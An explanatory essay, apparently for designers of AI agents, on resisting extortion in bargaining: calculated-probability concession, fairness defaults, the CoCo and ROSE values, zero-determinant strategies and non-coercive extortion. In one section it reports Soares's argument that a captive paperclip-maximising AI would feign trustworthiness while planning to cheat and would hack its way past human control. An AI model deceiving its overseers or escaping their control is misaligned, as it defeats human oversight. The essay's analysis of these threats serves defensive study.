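According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat can also make others fear or respect the threatener and make his later threats more credible, as with members of the mafia, though the effect on his reputation will probably be bad for him in most cases. If exposing one countess frightens nineteen others into paying, the Baron gains by exposing her, and no probability of giving in, even zero, will deter him.

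Even when the costs are clear, the threatener has to estimate the target's probability of paying quite accurately. Suppose the Countess pays 90% of the time, so a threat would cost the Baron 1 on average. If he thinks she pays 92% of the time, he expects to gain 1.2 and writes the letter. If she always refused, he would have to overestimate her probability of paying by more than 90 percentage points to make the same mistake. She can leave a wider margin for error by paying only half the time, but then each threat costs her 55 on average.

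A software agent can show others its probability more easily than a person can, since it could publish its rule and let them inspect its code. But the threatener must not be able to predict the individual draw. If he can rehearse on a copy that uses the same random numbers, he will threaten only when he knows the agent will give in. The risk analyst didn't let his boss see him roll the die, but he had offered to use a random number generator and commit to its starting number in advance. He would send a hash of the number, a short code that would later prove he hadn't changed it. An agent could use the same method to show that it hadn't cheated.

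A proposer can also exploit the rule by making repeated offers. He first offers $1 out of $10, which the responder accepts a little over half the time. If that fails, he offers an even split. One of Samin's readers estimated that the proposer would make about $7 on average this way and the responder about $3. Samin suggested rejecting all early offers from such a proposer and applying the rule only to his last one. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, perhaps because they tried their best alternative and it went badly. The reader who raised this didn't see how an agent could allow for such cases without becoming exploitable, since the agent often can't tell whether an improved offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

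### The fair outcome brings back the default

The agent still needs a default under this rule, because it uses one to work out the fair outcome. Bob's agent pays Alice at most a third of the time because it treats what she would have had without the threat as her fair outcome. Suppose it started instead from the disagreement point, where Alice has pressed the button and she has lost $500 and Bob $10,000. Avoiding this saves them $10,500 in total, and splitting the saving equally would leave Alice $4,750 richer than before she made her threat. Her demand for $1,000 is well below that, so the agent would always pay.

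A responder can also exploit the rule by choosing an unfair reference point. He could decide that $8 is his fair share of the $10 and accept an even split just under 40% of the time. A proposer who knew this would earn more on average by offering him $8.

A LessWrong discussion from July 2026, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, argues that rejecting unfair offers looks very much like a threat. If one player plans to keep $9 and the other says he will make sure they both get nothing unless he gets at least $5, the second player is promising to harm himself to change the first player's behaviour. Rejecting offers at random only makes this a milder threat. People who advise others both to reject unfair offers and never to give in to threats therefore seem to contradict themselves.

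Some replies appealed to the symmetry of the game, in which an even split is the obvious point of agreement. Others thought that "threat" should mean a consequence that the wider culture considers illegitimate. One participant argued that fairness can't come from the payoffs alone, and gave the example of two people dividing apples. One says that each apple is worth two units to him and one to the other, but his choice of units is arbitrary. If he says he is hungrier, the other can reply that he is also heavier. They have to agree on which facts matter before they can calculate anything. Samin leaves the choice open, and mentions the Shapley value, the ROSE value and people's intuitions as possible sources of a fair split.

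When two agents disagree about what is fair, they lose value even if both are honest. Suppose Carol believes she deserves $2,000 of the $3,000 gain from selling her machine because she spent months looking after it. She asks Bob's agent for $4,000. The agent's fair split gives her a gain of $1,500, so it buys with a probability just under 75%. Carol expects to gain about $1,500 and Bob about $750. Their combined loss averages $750 because the sale sometimes fails. If the agent instead names the price and offers $3,500, and Carol follows the same rule with her own idea of fairness, she sells with a probability just under two-thirds. The average loss is then $1,000.

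*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) earlier proposed a way to handle such disagreements without randomizing. An agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other party also gets less than the agent thinks that party deserves. Each side lists outcomes, each worse for both than the last, and they settle on one that both can accept. Armstrong suggested in reply that each party should get exactly what the other considers fair for it. Bob would then gain the $1,000 that Carol thinks he deserves, Carol would gain the $1,500 that his agent thinks she deserves, and they would throw away only $500.

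A critic objected that Armstrong's version gives neither party a reason to care how much the other gets, so a slightly spiteful party could reduce the other's share without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because each step that is worse for one party is also worse for the other. That small penalty has the same purpose as the margin below 5/6 in the ultimatum game.

The agents could also adjust their ideas of fairness when deals fail. One of Samin's readers argued that without such adjustment, complicated negotiations could go almost as badly as if the agents always refused. But an agent that adjusts whenever deals fail gives others a reason to make deals fail. Samin would let human children adjust, since they are learning to get along, but thinks an adult dealing with aliens probably should not, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

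### Stones, boulders and mortgages

The rule is meant to influence threateners who respond to incentives, but some don't. Samin imagines a stone with the word "Threat" written on it, which will do the same thing whatever the target's policy is. He recommends treating the stone like any other threatener, because a target who responds to the action regardless of what is behind it will have fewer stones thrown at him.

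One reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve for a boulder rolling towards him, even though he knows nothing about its payoffs and Samin's advice in that situation is to refuse. If everyone swerves for boulders, though, threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs are known. A driver should swerve for a boulder that rolled down by itself, but not for one that somebody made in order to influence drivers like him.

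Ordinary debts raise a similar problem. Another reader pointed out that a bank loses nothing by repossessing a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage, so an owner who followed the formula would never pay and would soon be homeless. Samin agreed that repossession isn't a threat, provided the bank acts in its own interest and nobody has altered that interest to extract payment. He needs the second condition because of cases like Alice's $700 bet on Bob's ruin.

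The agent can skip the classification only when refusal would leave the other party worse off than the fair outcome. If refusal leaves them no worse off, the agent still has to find out why, which brings back the disputes about defaults and hidden motives. It may also have to identify who sent the message, not just who delivered it. One participant compared a boulder to customer service staff who have no authority to change the terms they offer. Another argued that the relevant agent is whoever sent the messenger. If a threatener used software to send its demands, the threatener's gains and losses would be the ones that matter.

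The rule also lacks a complete theoretical basis. Samin presents it as a strategy for agents that follow logical decision theory, an umbrella term for functional, updateless and similar decision theories. When a reader asked whether anyone had a formal version of the theory that yields these results, another recalled Yudkowsky saying that this was an open problem. Someone else questioned why the target's policy should shape the threatener's behaviour rather than the reverse, since the threatener has the same incentive to adopt a fixed policy and let the target adapt.

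### Why this doesn't make an agent generous

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, warns against thinking that such agents are friendly by nature. They cooperate when cooperating gets them more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, they leave the $1,000 box because whether the predictor puts $1 million in the other box depends on their choice. This is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if someone fills the boxes without regard to what the agents will do, they take both. They also normally defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if their partner is a rock that always cooperates.

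Soares's main example is an AI that wants only paperclips and is held by humans who can decide whether to release it. Some people hope it would give them half the universe in return for its freedom. Soares argues that this works only if the humans can tell whether this particular AI will keep its promise, and release it only if it will. Suppose they look at its code, guess they have a 50% chance of getting half the universe, and decide that an expected quarter is good enough. They would also release a traitor that looked the same to them, and it would get twice as many paperclips as an honest AI by keeping everything. The AI has an incentive to be understandable to the humans, but a stronger one to look trustworthy while planning to cheat.

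Soares lists further obstacles. The humans would have to judge what share they were being offered and specify what they wanted done with their half. The paperclip AI might also deal instead with a competing AI that settled for less. He thinks people who understood an AI well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build one that did good things without a bargain. He also thinks threatening the paperclip AI wouldn't help, because it would expect others to imitate any threatener it gave in to. All this assumes the humans keep control of the AI, but he expects it would just hack its way past them.

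A good trading partner in this sense keeps its bargains with people who can tell whether it will, and who would otherwise refuse to deal with it. The rule protects the agent from unfair demands but doesn't stop it from making them. In the ultimatum game, an agent that follows the rule as a responder could still offer $1 as the proposer if it knows that the other player will accept anything. A customer who can't judge the quality of what he is buying, or has no other supplier, is in much the same position as that player.

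If the principal wants the agent to treat people fairly even when they can't punish it, the designer has to give it a further reason to do so. *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* discusses someone who makes all the decisions and a second person who has no power to punish him. Fairness still seems to matter there, so one participant suggested that it may belong in an agent's goals and not only in its strategy. The participant was torn, because an agent with such a goal would have to help random strangers, even aliens, during its ordinary business.

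## Bargaining solutions that do not reward the power to harm: the ROSE value

An agent that gives in with a calculated probability needs a fair split to base the calculation on, and Samin left open where that split should come from. A bargaining solution is a formula for finding one. It takes a description of what two parties could do, together or against each other, and returns the payoff each should get. Some of the best-known solutions give a party more if it is better at hurting the other, which should worry anyone designing agents to resist extortion.

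### How threats enter the formula

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), treated the disagreement point as fixed. His solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point. If they can pay each other and care only about money, they split the gain equally, so Bob would buy Carol's machine for $3,500.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, included threats in his model of bargaining. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) describe the model in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, each party first declares what it will do if talks fail, and the two declarations set the disagreement point. The parties then share the gain from agreeing, equally if they can pay each other. In that case, every dollar by which Alice would be ahead of Bob after a breakdown adds 50 cents to what she gets from the agreement, so she profits from any threat that would hurt Bob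 more than it hurts her. Nash's model requires the parties to carry out their threats if talks fail, and Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley reduced Nash's two stages to a short formula:

- Alice gets ½*s* + ½*d*.
- Bob gets ½*s* − ½*d*.

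Here *s* is the largest total the two can earn by acting together, and *d* is the lead Alice can secure in a contest where she tries to maximize her payoff minus Bob's and Bob tries to minimize it. Adam and Ehud Kalai independently found the same formula and named the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

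| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 if the second vendor took the airport. In the contest over the difference in their earnings, both again choose the beach, where the first vendor earns $200 more. The CoCo value therefore gives him 340 + 100 = $440 and the second vendor 340 − 100 = $240. To reach this split, the first vendor sells at the beach and pays the other $160 to work at the airport.

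### A button that nobody presses

Now suppose Alice and Bob can do a job that pays each of them $5 if both do their share, and nothing otherwise. The largest total is $10 and neither can earn more than the other, so each gets $5.

Then Alice acquires a button that costs her $1 to press and costs Bob $6. Pressing it puts her $5 further ahead of him whatever he does, so *d* rises from 0 to 5. The CoCo value now gives her 5 + 2.50 = $7.50 and Bob $2.50, even though she never presses the button and the job still pays $10. Nash's two stages give the same split. If talks fail and she presses the button, she has −$1 and Bob has −$6, a total of −$7. Agreement raises the total by $17, and each gets half of that gain, $8.50, which brings her to $7.50 and him to $2.50.

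The formula gives Alice more when her button would do Bob more harm. If pressing it would cost him $60, she gets $34.50 and he loses $24.50, so he would have been better off never meeting her. Diffractor's LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* warns that a CoCo rule gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, purely for use in negotiations. If someone has an option that they would neither gain nor lose by using, but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule gives them $500 for it.

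The harm to the owner does matter. Alice would gain nothing from a button that hurt her as much as it hurt Bob. Kohlberg and Neyman use this to estimate how much corrupt officials can extract. When a very large number of people can produce only with one regulator's approval, the formula gives that regulator 25% of the output. Two regulators together get 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if either one's approval is enough. If the expected punishment for a groundless refusal equals a fraction *c* of the lost output, the single regulator's share is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a punishment of half the lost output cuts it from 25% to about 6%.

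Kohlberg and Neyman offer these figures as a measure of temptation, which is a reasonable use of the formula. Kalai and Kalai imagine an arbitrator who would prescribe the split, and an AI agent that accepted the arbitrator's split would pay Alice for her button.

### The property Diffractor gives up

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, prove that only the CoCo value meets a short list of requirements. For games without private information, there are five: (1) the parties must achieve the largest possible total; (2) adding a constant to one party's payoffs must add the same constant to its share; (3) a party that comes out ahead in every outcome must not get the smaller share; (4) adding options that duplicate mixtures of existing ones must change nothing; and (5) gaining an option must never lower a party's share. Any other solution has to break at least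 one of these requirements, and Diffractor chooses to break the fifth.

The game of Chicken shows why it should fail, even though it sounds harmless. Suppose one car came from the factory without a steering wheel. A sensible opponent swerves, and with the payoffs used earlier, the driver who can't steer gets 5. If his car had a steering wheel, the two drivers would go back to tossing a coin and get an average of 2 each, so the extra option lowers his payoff by 3. The CoCo value avoids this drop only by giving him 2 in both cases, since the opponent can threaten a driver who can't steer with a crash.

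The proof that leads to the CoCo value relies on the same requirement. In the first step, Alice can only carry out her threat, so Bob might well concede a lot. In the next, she gets her other options back, and the requirement means she can't do worse than before. Diffractor objects that Bob may be generous to someone who, through bad luck, can't avoid harming him, without owing anything to someone who could simply stop.

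Diffractor first tried changing the disagreement point to the outcome where each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. The parties would then split the gain over that outcome equally. Alice wouldn't press the button if talks failed, because it costs her $1, so she and Bob would get $5 each. But many games have several such outcomes, with no obvious way to choose among them. A small change in someone's preferences can also change the split a lot. If pressing the button earned Alice one cent, she would press it when talks failed, and her share would rise from $5 to about $8.

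A commenter defended the CoCo disagreement point, arguing that harsh threats need not be bluffs that exist only because the other side gives in. An updateless agent can adopt any policy, including going straight in Chicken if bargaining fails. The commenter preferred a disagreement point that reflects what happens after bargaining fails, but noted that nobody can observe this if the parties always agree.

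### How the ROSE value works

Diffractor's next post replaces the contest over who can get further ahead. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction", and for two parties it works like this:

1. A coin toss decides who has the initiative. Suppose Alice wins it.
2. She chooses an act, expecting Bob to respond with whatever is best for himself.
3. She pays him just enough to choose the response that gives the two of them the largest total instead. She keeps that total minus what he would have had by suiting himself. The most she can keep in this way is her extractable surplus, *E*(Alice).
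4. Bob then proposes that they follow the best joint plan of all, worth *s*. He guarantees Alice her extractable surplus and keeps the rest.

If Bob wins the toss, they swap roles. The ROSE value is the average of the two results:

- Alice gets ½*s* + ½[*E*(Alice) − *E*(Bob)].
- Bob gets ½*s* + ½[*E*(Bob) − *E*(Alice)].

In the job without a button, the total is $10 when Alice does her share, and Bob would get $5 by acting in his own interest, so she can extract the remaining $5. Bob can extract the same from her, and they get $5 each. If she also presses her button, the total falls to $3 and Bob's best payoff falls to −$1, so she can extract only $3 − (−$1) = $4, which is $1 less because pressing the button costs her $1. Bob can still extract $5, because Alice would not press the button for her own benefit. The split stays at $5 each.

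Diffractor proves a general version of this. If every player in any game gains the ability to destroy any player's payoff, up to some limit, without giving anything up and alongside any other move, the ROSE values don't change. The limits can differ, so one player may be able to destroy a lot and another nothing. Destruction reduces the total and the victim's best payoff by the same amount, so the difference between them, which is what the attacker can extract, doesn't grow.

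| Situation | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint job, no button | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| Joint job, button costs her $1 and him $6 | $7.50, $2.50 | $5, $5 |
| Joint job, button costs her $1 and him $60 | $34.50, −$24.50 | $5, $5 |
| No job, button costs her $500 and him $10,000 | $4,750, −$4,750 | $0, $0 |
| No job, button earns her $200 and costs him $10,000 | $5,100, −$5,100 | $200, −$200 |

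In the last row, Alice truly prefers to press. Under ROSE, Bob pays her the $200 she gives up by not pressing, regardless of how much he would lose if she pressed. She still has a reason to acquire or fake such a preference, but Bob would pay her only as much as the preference is worth.

Diffractor took two attempts to extend the idea to larger groups. The first used the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds as the group assembles in random order. It failed in an example where a shared house contains a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player that loses $1 if it doesn't explode, and an explosion leaves everyone with zero. The first attempt gave the bomb slightly more than −$1, so it would explode and get zero instead. The final version ranks all the players by initiative and averages over every possible ranking, which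 guarantees each player at least what it could secure alone.

### Games with several answers

When the parties can't pay each other, the method needs an imaginary currency to compare their payoffs. The exchange rate depends on the outcome being considered. An outcome is a ROSE point if running the calculation at that outcome's exchange rate gives the same outcome. A game can have several ROSE points, and one of Diffractor's examples has three. If Alice and Bob favour different ones, they still have to bargain over which to choose.

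Diffractor's preferred answer is for the parties to bargain over which point to choose, and to repeat the process if that bargaining also has several ROSE points. Each round should raise the worst result either party can expect, until they are arguing over very little. Diffractor had not proved that this works. One reader asked what would stop an obstinate player from threatening everything over the small difference that remains. Diffractor conceded that such players may exist and said an agent can at least make sure they don't gain from it. A reviewer of the post thought that all the original points might remain after every round.

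Both parties prefer every ROSE point in a bargaining game to a coin toss that gives the winner his favourite outcome, limited only by the loser's freedom to walk away. Nash's 1950 solution doesn't guarantee this. An agent that can't tell which ROSE point is right could still use this property to reject some proposals. ROSE points also mostly stay the same when disagreement becomes more painful. In Diffractor's illustration, two parties who have settled on a deal discover that sharks will eat them if they disagree. They should keep the deal unless the old disagreement point had been limiting how much one of them could reasonably demand.

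For an agent in a real market, the gaps in the theory matter as much as which point a bargaining solution picks. Kalai and Kalai's value is quick to compute and has a version for parties with private information, if they can check the facts afterwards. For ROSE values, Diffractor lists efficient computation and an extension to private information as open problems.

### Alice's timer

The theorem covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the target does. Diffractor admits the theorem doesn't cover conditional threats, which spoil all the target's options except the ones that suit the threatener. Alice's timer is a conditional threat because it presses the button unless Bob has sent her $1,000.

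Suppose Alice's moves include arming the timer and Bob's include sending the money. If Alice has the initiative and arms it, Bob's best response is to pay, which leaves him with −$1,000. The payment only moves money between them, so their total payoff is zero and her extractable surplus is 0 − (−1,000) = $1,000. If Bob has the initiative, he refuses to pay and Alice leaves the timer alone, so he extracts nothing. The ROSE value averages these results, so Bob pays her $500.

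Under ROSE, the payment Alice gets for this threat depends on how much she gains from it, not how much it hurts Bob, which Diffractor says is true of conditional threats in general. Bob would still owe $500 if the button destroyed $100,000, whereas the CoCo value would then charge him $49,750. But Alice can get more by demanding more. A timer set to $9,000 would earn her $4,500. Diffractor points out that ROSE never gives a player more than the best result available to that player in the game itself, before any side payments. This limit protects Bob when Alice uses the threat to secure an act of limited value to her, but not when she demands a payment, because a larger demand raises the best result available to her.

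### The baker

A reader raised the opposite worry, that ROSE gives honest sellers too little. A baker has made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Under ROSE, the customer pays one cent. If the bread is worth $3 to her, she would pay $1.50 under the CoCo value.

The low price follows from the property that makes ROSE resist threats. For the customer, a baker who bins the bread has done the same as one who hands it over and then destroys $3 of her welfare at no cost to himself. A rule that ignores free destruction has to ignore this too. Diffractor also proves that, when one party can act and the other can only pay, ROSE is the only solution that meets five conditions:

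- Each party gets at least what it could secure alone.
- Duplicate options change nothing.
- The parties achieve the largest total.
- The party who acts never loses by having more options.
- Free destruction has no effect.

Anyone who thinks the baker deserves more must reject one of these, and the last is the obvious one to reject. The formula does not take into account who owns the bread.

The reader who raised the problem suggested that the baker phone the customer before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and she is certain to want the bread, she commits to paying $1.01. If there is a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does. These payments cover his costs on average, but only if she keeps her commitment after he has baked the bread, as the passenger in Parfit's hitchhiker does once he is safe. The baker's expected profit is still one cent. Kalai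 and Kalai discuss a game with the same structure, in which one party can give up $1 to bring the other $3. The CoCo value sets the payment at $2, so each gains $1.

ROSE also gives the weaker hot-dog vendor less than the CoCo value does. If the first vendor has the initiative, he goes to the beach. The second could earn $100 by joining him there but only $80 at the airport, so the first pays him $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the second vendor has the initiative, he goes to the beach and can extract $140. On average, the first vendor gets $560 and the second $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value. By competing at the beach, the second vendor would cost his rival $300 and gain only $20. He gets little for that power under ROSE, although most people would consider setting up a cart at the beach competition rather than a threat.

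The baker does better if his moves include binding himself to hand over the bread only for a posted price. At a posted price of $3, his extractable surplus rises from $0 to $3, and the ROSE value gives him $1.50. By the same reasoning, Carol would sell her machine for $3,500 if she could post any price up to $5,000. This agrees with Diffractor's example of a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, which sells for $9.

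But the baker gets half of his posted price for the same reason that Alice gets half of her demand. Throwing away the bread and pressing the button would both earn nothing if done unconditionally. A reviewer of the post had noted that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional bonuses. An agent that used ROSE as its fair split would need some further reason to count the baker's posted price as legitimate but exclude Alice's timer.

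Another reader doubted that a bargaining solution should resist every conditional threat. If you could break into his house and steal his gold, his ability to defend it would make stealing much worse for you, and he didn't think you should be able to ignore that and demand the gold anyway. A lock, like a timer, harms only people who choose the wrong option, so distinguishing the two requires a view about who owns the gold.

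Diffractor kept looking for a stronger solution. A comment under the post announced a candidate that seemed to escape conditional threats. A later edit retracted that claim and described a replacement that provably escapes them, with "lots of work left to be done on it".

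## Extortion without an explicit threat: repeated games and conditional payments

Alice's timer comes with a demand, so Bob's agent knows it has something to refuse. A partner who never states a threat can still exploit the agent. The partner can interact with the agent repeatedly and cooperate just often enough to keep it cooperating, or offer rewards that change how other people behave.

### A partner who takes three times as much

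In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so a single round between selfish players ends with 1 point each. Over many rounds, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split on an opponent in this repeated game.

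Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. Call a player's average score minus the 1 point from mutual defection his surplus. If Alice is the extortioner and Bob the other player, she can enforce

*s*(Alice) − 1 = χ × [*s*(Bob) − 1]

where *s* is the average score per round and χ, the extortion factor, is any number above 1 that she likes. She only needs to remember the previous round. For a factor of three, one such strategy is:

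| Previous round | Alice's surplus | Bob's surplus | Alice's surplus minus 3 × Bob's | Alice now cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only Alice cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because the proof uses determinants that equal zero, but this one can be explained without them. The fourth column measures how far the round left Alice above or below her intended ratio, and she adjusts her chance of cooperating by 1/26 for each point. If she has just cooperated, she subtracts 4/26 or 13/26 from 100%, and if she has just defected, she adds 7/26 or nothing to zero. In a long game, she must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back, so the reductions and increases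 cancel out. The fourth column therefore averages zero, whatever Bob does, and her surplus is three times his.

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. He averages about 1.91 points a round and she averages about 3.73, more than the 3 points she would get from steady mutual cooperation. If he always defects, they soon get 1 point each. A larger factor raises Alice's average when Bob always cooperates, but never above 4.33, and as she approaches that limit, his gain from cooperating instead of defecting approaches zero.

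"Extortion" is a debatable name for this because, as with Armstrong's examples, the label depends on the default. If the default is mutual defection, Bob gains 0.91 points a round, and Alice looks more like Carol with her $4,700 machine than like someone with a button. If the default is mutual cooperation, Bob loses 1.09 points a round.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose Bob's agent adjusts its behaviour in small steps and keeps whatever raises its score. Under Alice's strategy, its score can rise only if hers rises three times as much, and it scores highest when it always cooperates. Press and Dyson simulated learners of this kind against an extortion factor of five. All the runs they show ended at the extortioner's best result, with 3.94 points for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. They had not proved that every such learner would reach that result, but they thought it likely.

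A longer memory doesn't help the agent against an opponent who remembers only one round. Press and Dyson prove that for any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that remembers only one round scores exactly as well. Alice can also use a related strategy to fix Bob's average score at any value between 1 and 3, whatever he does. By slowly changing that score, she could reward any habit she chose and so train his agent to adopt it.

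Bob, the agent, can do better only if he considers that Alice might change her strategy in response to him. Press and Dyson say that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, and Bob can refuse her split in the hope of a better one. He can again use the rule of giving in with a calculated probability. If the fair result is 3 points each, he can comply in up to about 73% of such relationships and defect in the rest, and Alice will still score less on average than she would by being fair. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only loses him points. Like the Baron, she has chosen a rule that Bob, as a learner, treats as a fact.

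### What people did

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested such strategies on 60 first-year students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds for money without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a computer program. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but never came out ahead of the other player.

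The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as they must in theory, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous programs. Against the stronger extortionate program, people who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they cared about equality.

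Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the students had needed more time, or had resented an opponent they took to be an unfair person. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), they ran the two stronger programs against 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer.

| Rounds | Told it was a computer? | Which program earned more |
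|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.94 points a round against 2.26 |

In the last condition, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, slightly more than mutual cooperation pays. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also have cooperated because punishing a fixed program is pointless. The researchers leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who never changed strategy.

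An AI agent that learns from its own score is most like the students who gave in. It may play far more than 500 rounds, and it won't refuse out of resentment unless its designer gives it something similar.

When people are free to choose their own strategies, extortion seems to depend on the setting. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Elsewhere, their attempts ended cooperation. Unequal power also helps people extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players held a stronger position than the rest of their group, and 13 out of 29 in one treatment used it to extort. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1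 for those who didn't, and their partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

### Whether extortion lasts

When two extortioners meet and each insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so they get 1 point each. A lone cooperator among them gets 1.91 points from every encounter, more than they get from one another, so cooperators spread. Hilbe and colleagues report this instability as a main finding of the evolutionary studies, including *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). The process can even end up favouring generous strategies. Extortioners do well if they keep their strategy while everyone else adapts, or if they adapt more slowly than their opponents.

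A principal has some reason not to want an extortionate agent, because if a company runs the same extortioner for thousands of customers, the copies will do badly whenever they meet. But a principal may want one anyway. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that people elected representatives who got other groups to contribute while holding back themselves. A principal who picks an agent by how far it outscores its opponents is likely to choose an extortioner too.

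### What the agent would have to watch

To detect a zero-determinant strategy, the agent needs a running account of what each side has gained from the whole relationship, because there may be no messages to read. If many copies of the agent are running, they have to share that account, or the partner can start afresh with each one.

An unequal split of the gains doesn't prove extortion. Suppose Bob's storage supplier makes $300 a year from his account, which is worth $100 a year more to Bob than his next best option. The supplier gains three times as much as Bob, but it may simply charge everyone the same price. How a partner behaves after getting ahead at the agent's expense is better evidence. In the experiments, the generous programs always cooperated after defecting against a cooperator, while the stronger extortioner did so 54% of the time. But a supplier who ships faulty goods for three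 weeks because a machine has broken also fails to make up for it, and an agent that drops him may lose a good partner. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition requires an exact algebraic relationship between the probabilities, and a limited record of dealings can only suggest one.

The agent could avoid the diagnosis by playing tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Over a long game, this keeps the two scores equal, and the only equal scores on Alice's line are 1 and 1. She gets no extra share, while a fair partner still gets 3 points a round. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when players take turns.

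Tit-for-tat has two drawbacks. When one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points until another accident breaks the cycle. A more forgiving version avoids this, but an extortioner can exploit its forgiveness. Tit-for-tat also gives Alice no reward for becoming slightly fairer, since a factor of 1.1 leaves her with 1 point, just as a factor of three does. *Outlearning extortioners* favours "unbending" strategies, which hold firm so that the extortioner has to learn. The designer would need to choose such a strategy before deployment and stop the agent from learning to abandon it, because against a fixed extortioner every small step towards compliance raises the agent's score.

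### A reward that works as a threat

An agent that refuses to give in to threats of punishment can still be extorted by someone who promises only to pay people. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the extortioner demands a fee and commits to rewarding somebody if the target doesn't pay. Here is one of the paper's games, with payoffs in euros listed for Bob first, then Carol.

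| | Carol plays Left | Carol plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bob plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is better for Bob whatever Carol does, and Right is better for Carol whatever Bob does. So they play Bottom and Right and get 10 each, the best result for both. Alice, who isn't in the game, makes a commitment before they play. She tells Bob that unless he gives her €2, she will give Carol €3 whenever Carol plays Left.

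If Bob pays, nothing else changes, and he ends up with 8. If he declines, Left becomes better for Carol, giving her 11 instead of 10. Bob still does best with Bottom, but now gets only 6. So he pays, and Alice collects €2 without having to pay Carol. With this threat, Alice could have asked Bob for any fee below €4, and any promised reward above €2 would have been enough to make Carol switch to Left.

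| | Bob | Carol | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no offer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Bob pays the fee | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Bob declines | 6 | 11 | −3 | 14 |

Alice would lose by keeping her promise, so the promise has to be binding. Ramírez and colleagues point to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. They also expect that bots could search public records for games worth exploiting.

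The second version is stranger because the promised reward goes to the target. The game is the same except that if Bob plays Top, Carol gets 6 from Left and 4 from Right. Alice asks Bob for €2 and says that otherwise she will give him €3 whenever he plays Top. With the bonus, Top is better for Bob whatever Carol does. Carol can see this and switches to Left, so the bonus hurts Bob. He ends up with 7 (4 plus the bonus), whereas paying Alice leaves him with 8.

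### Ways to turn the offer down

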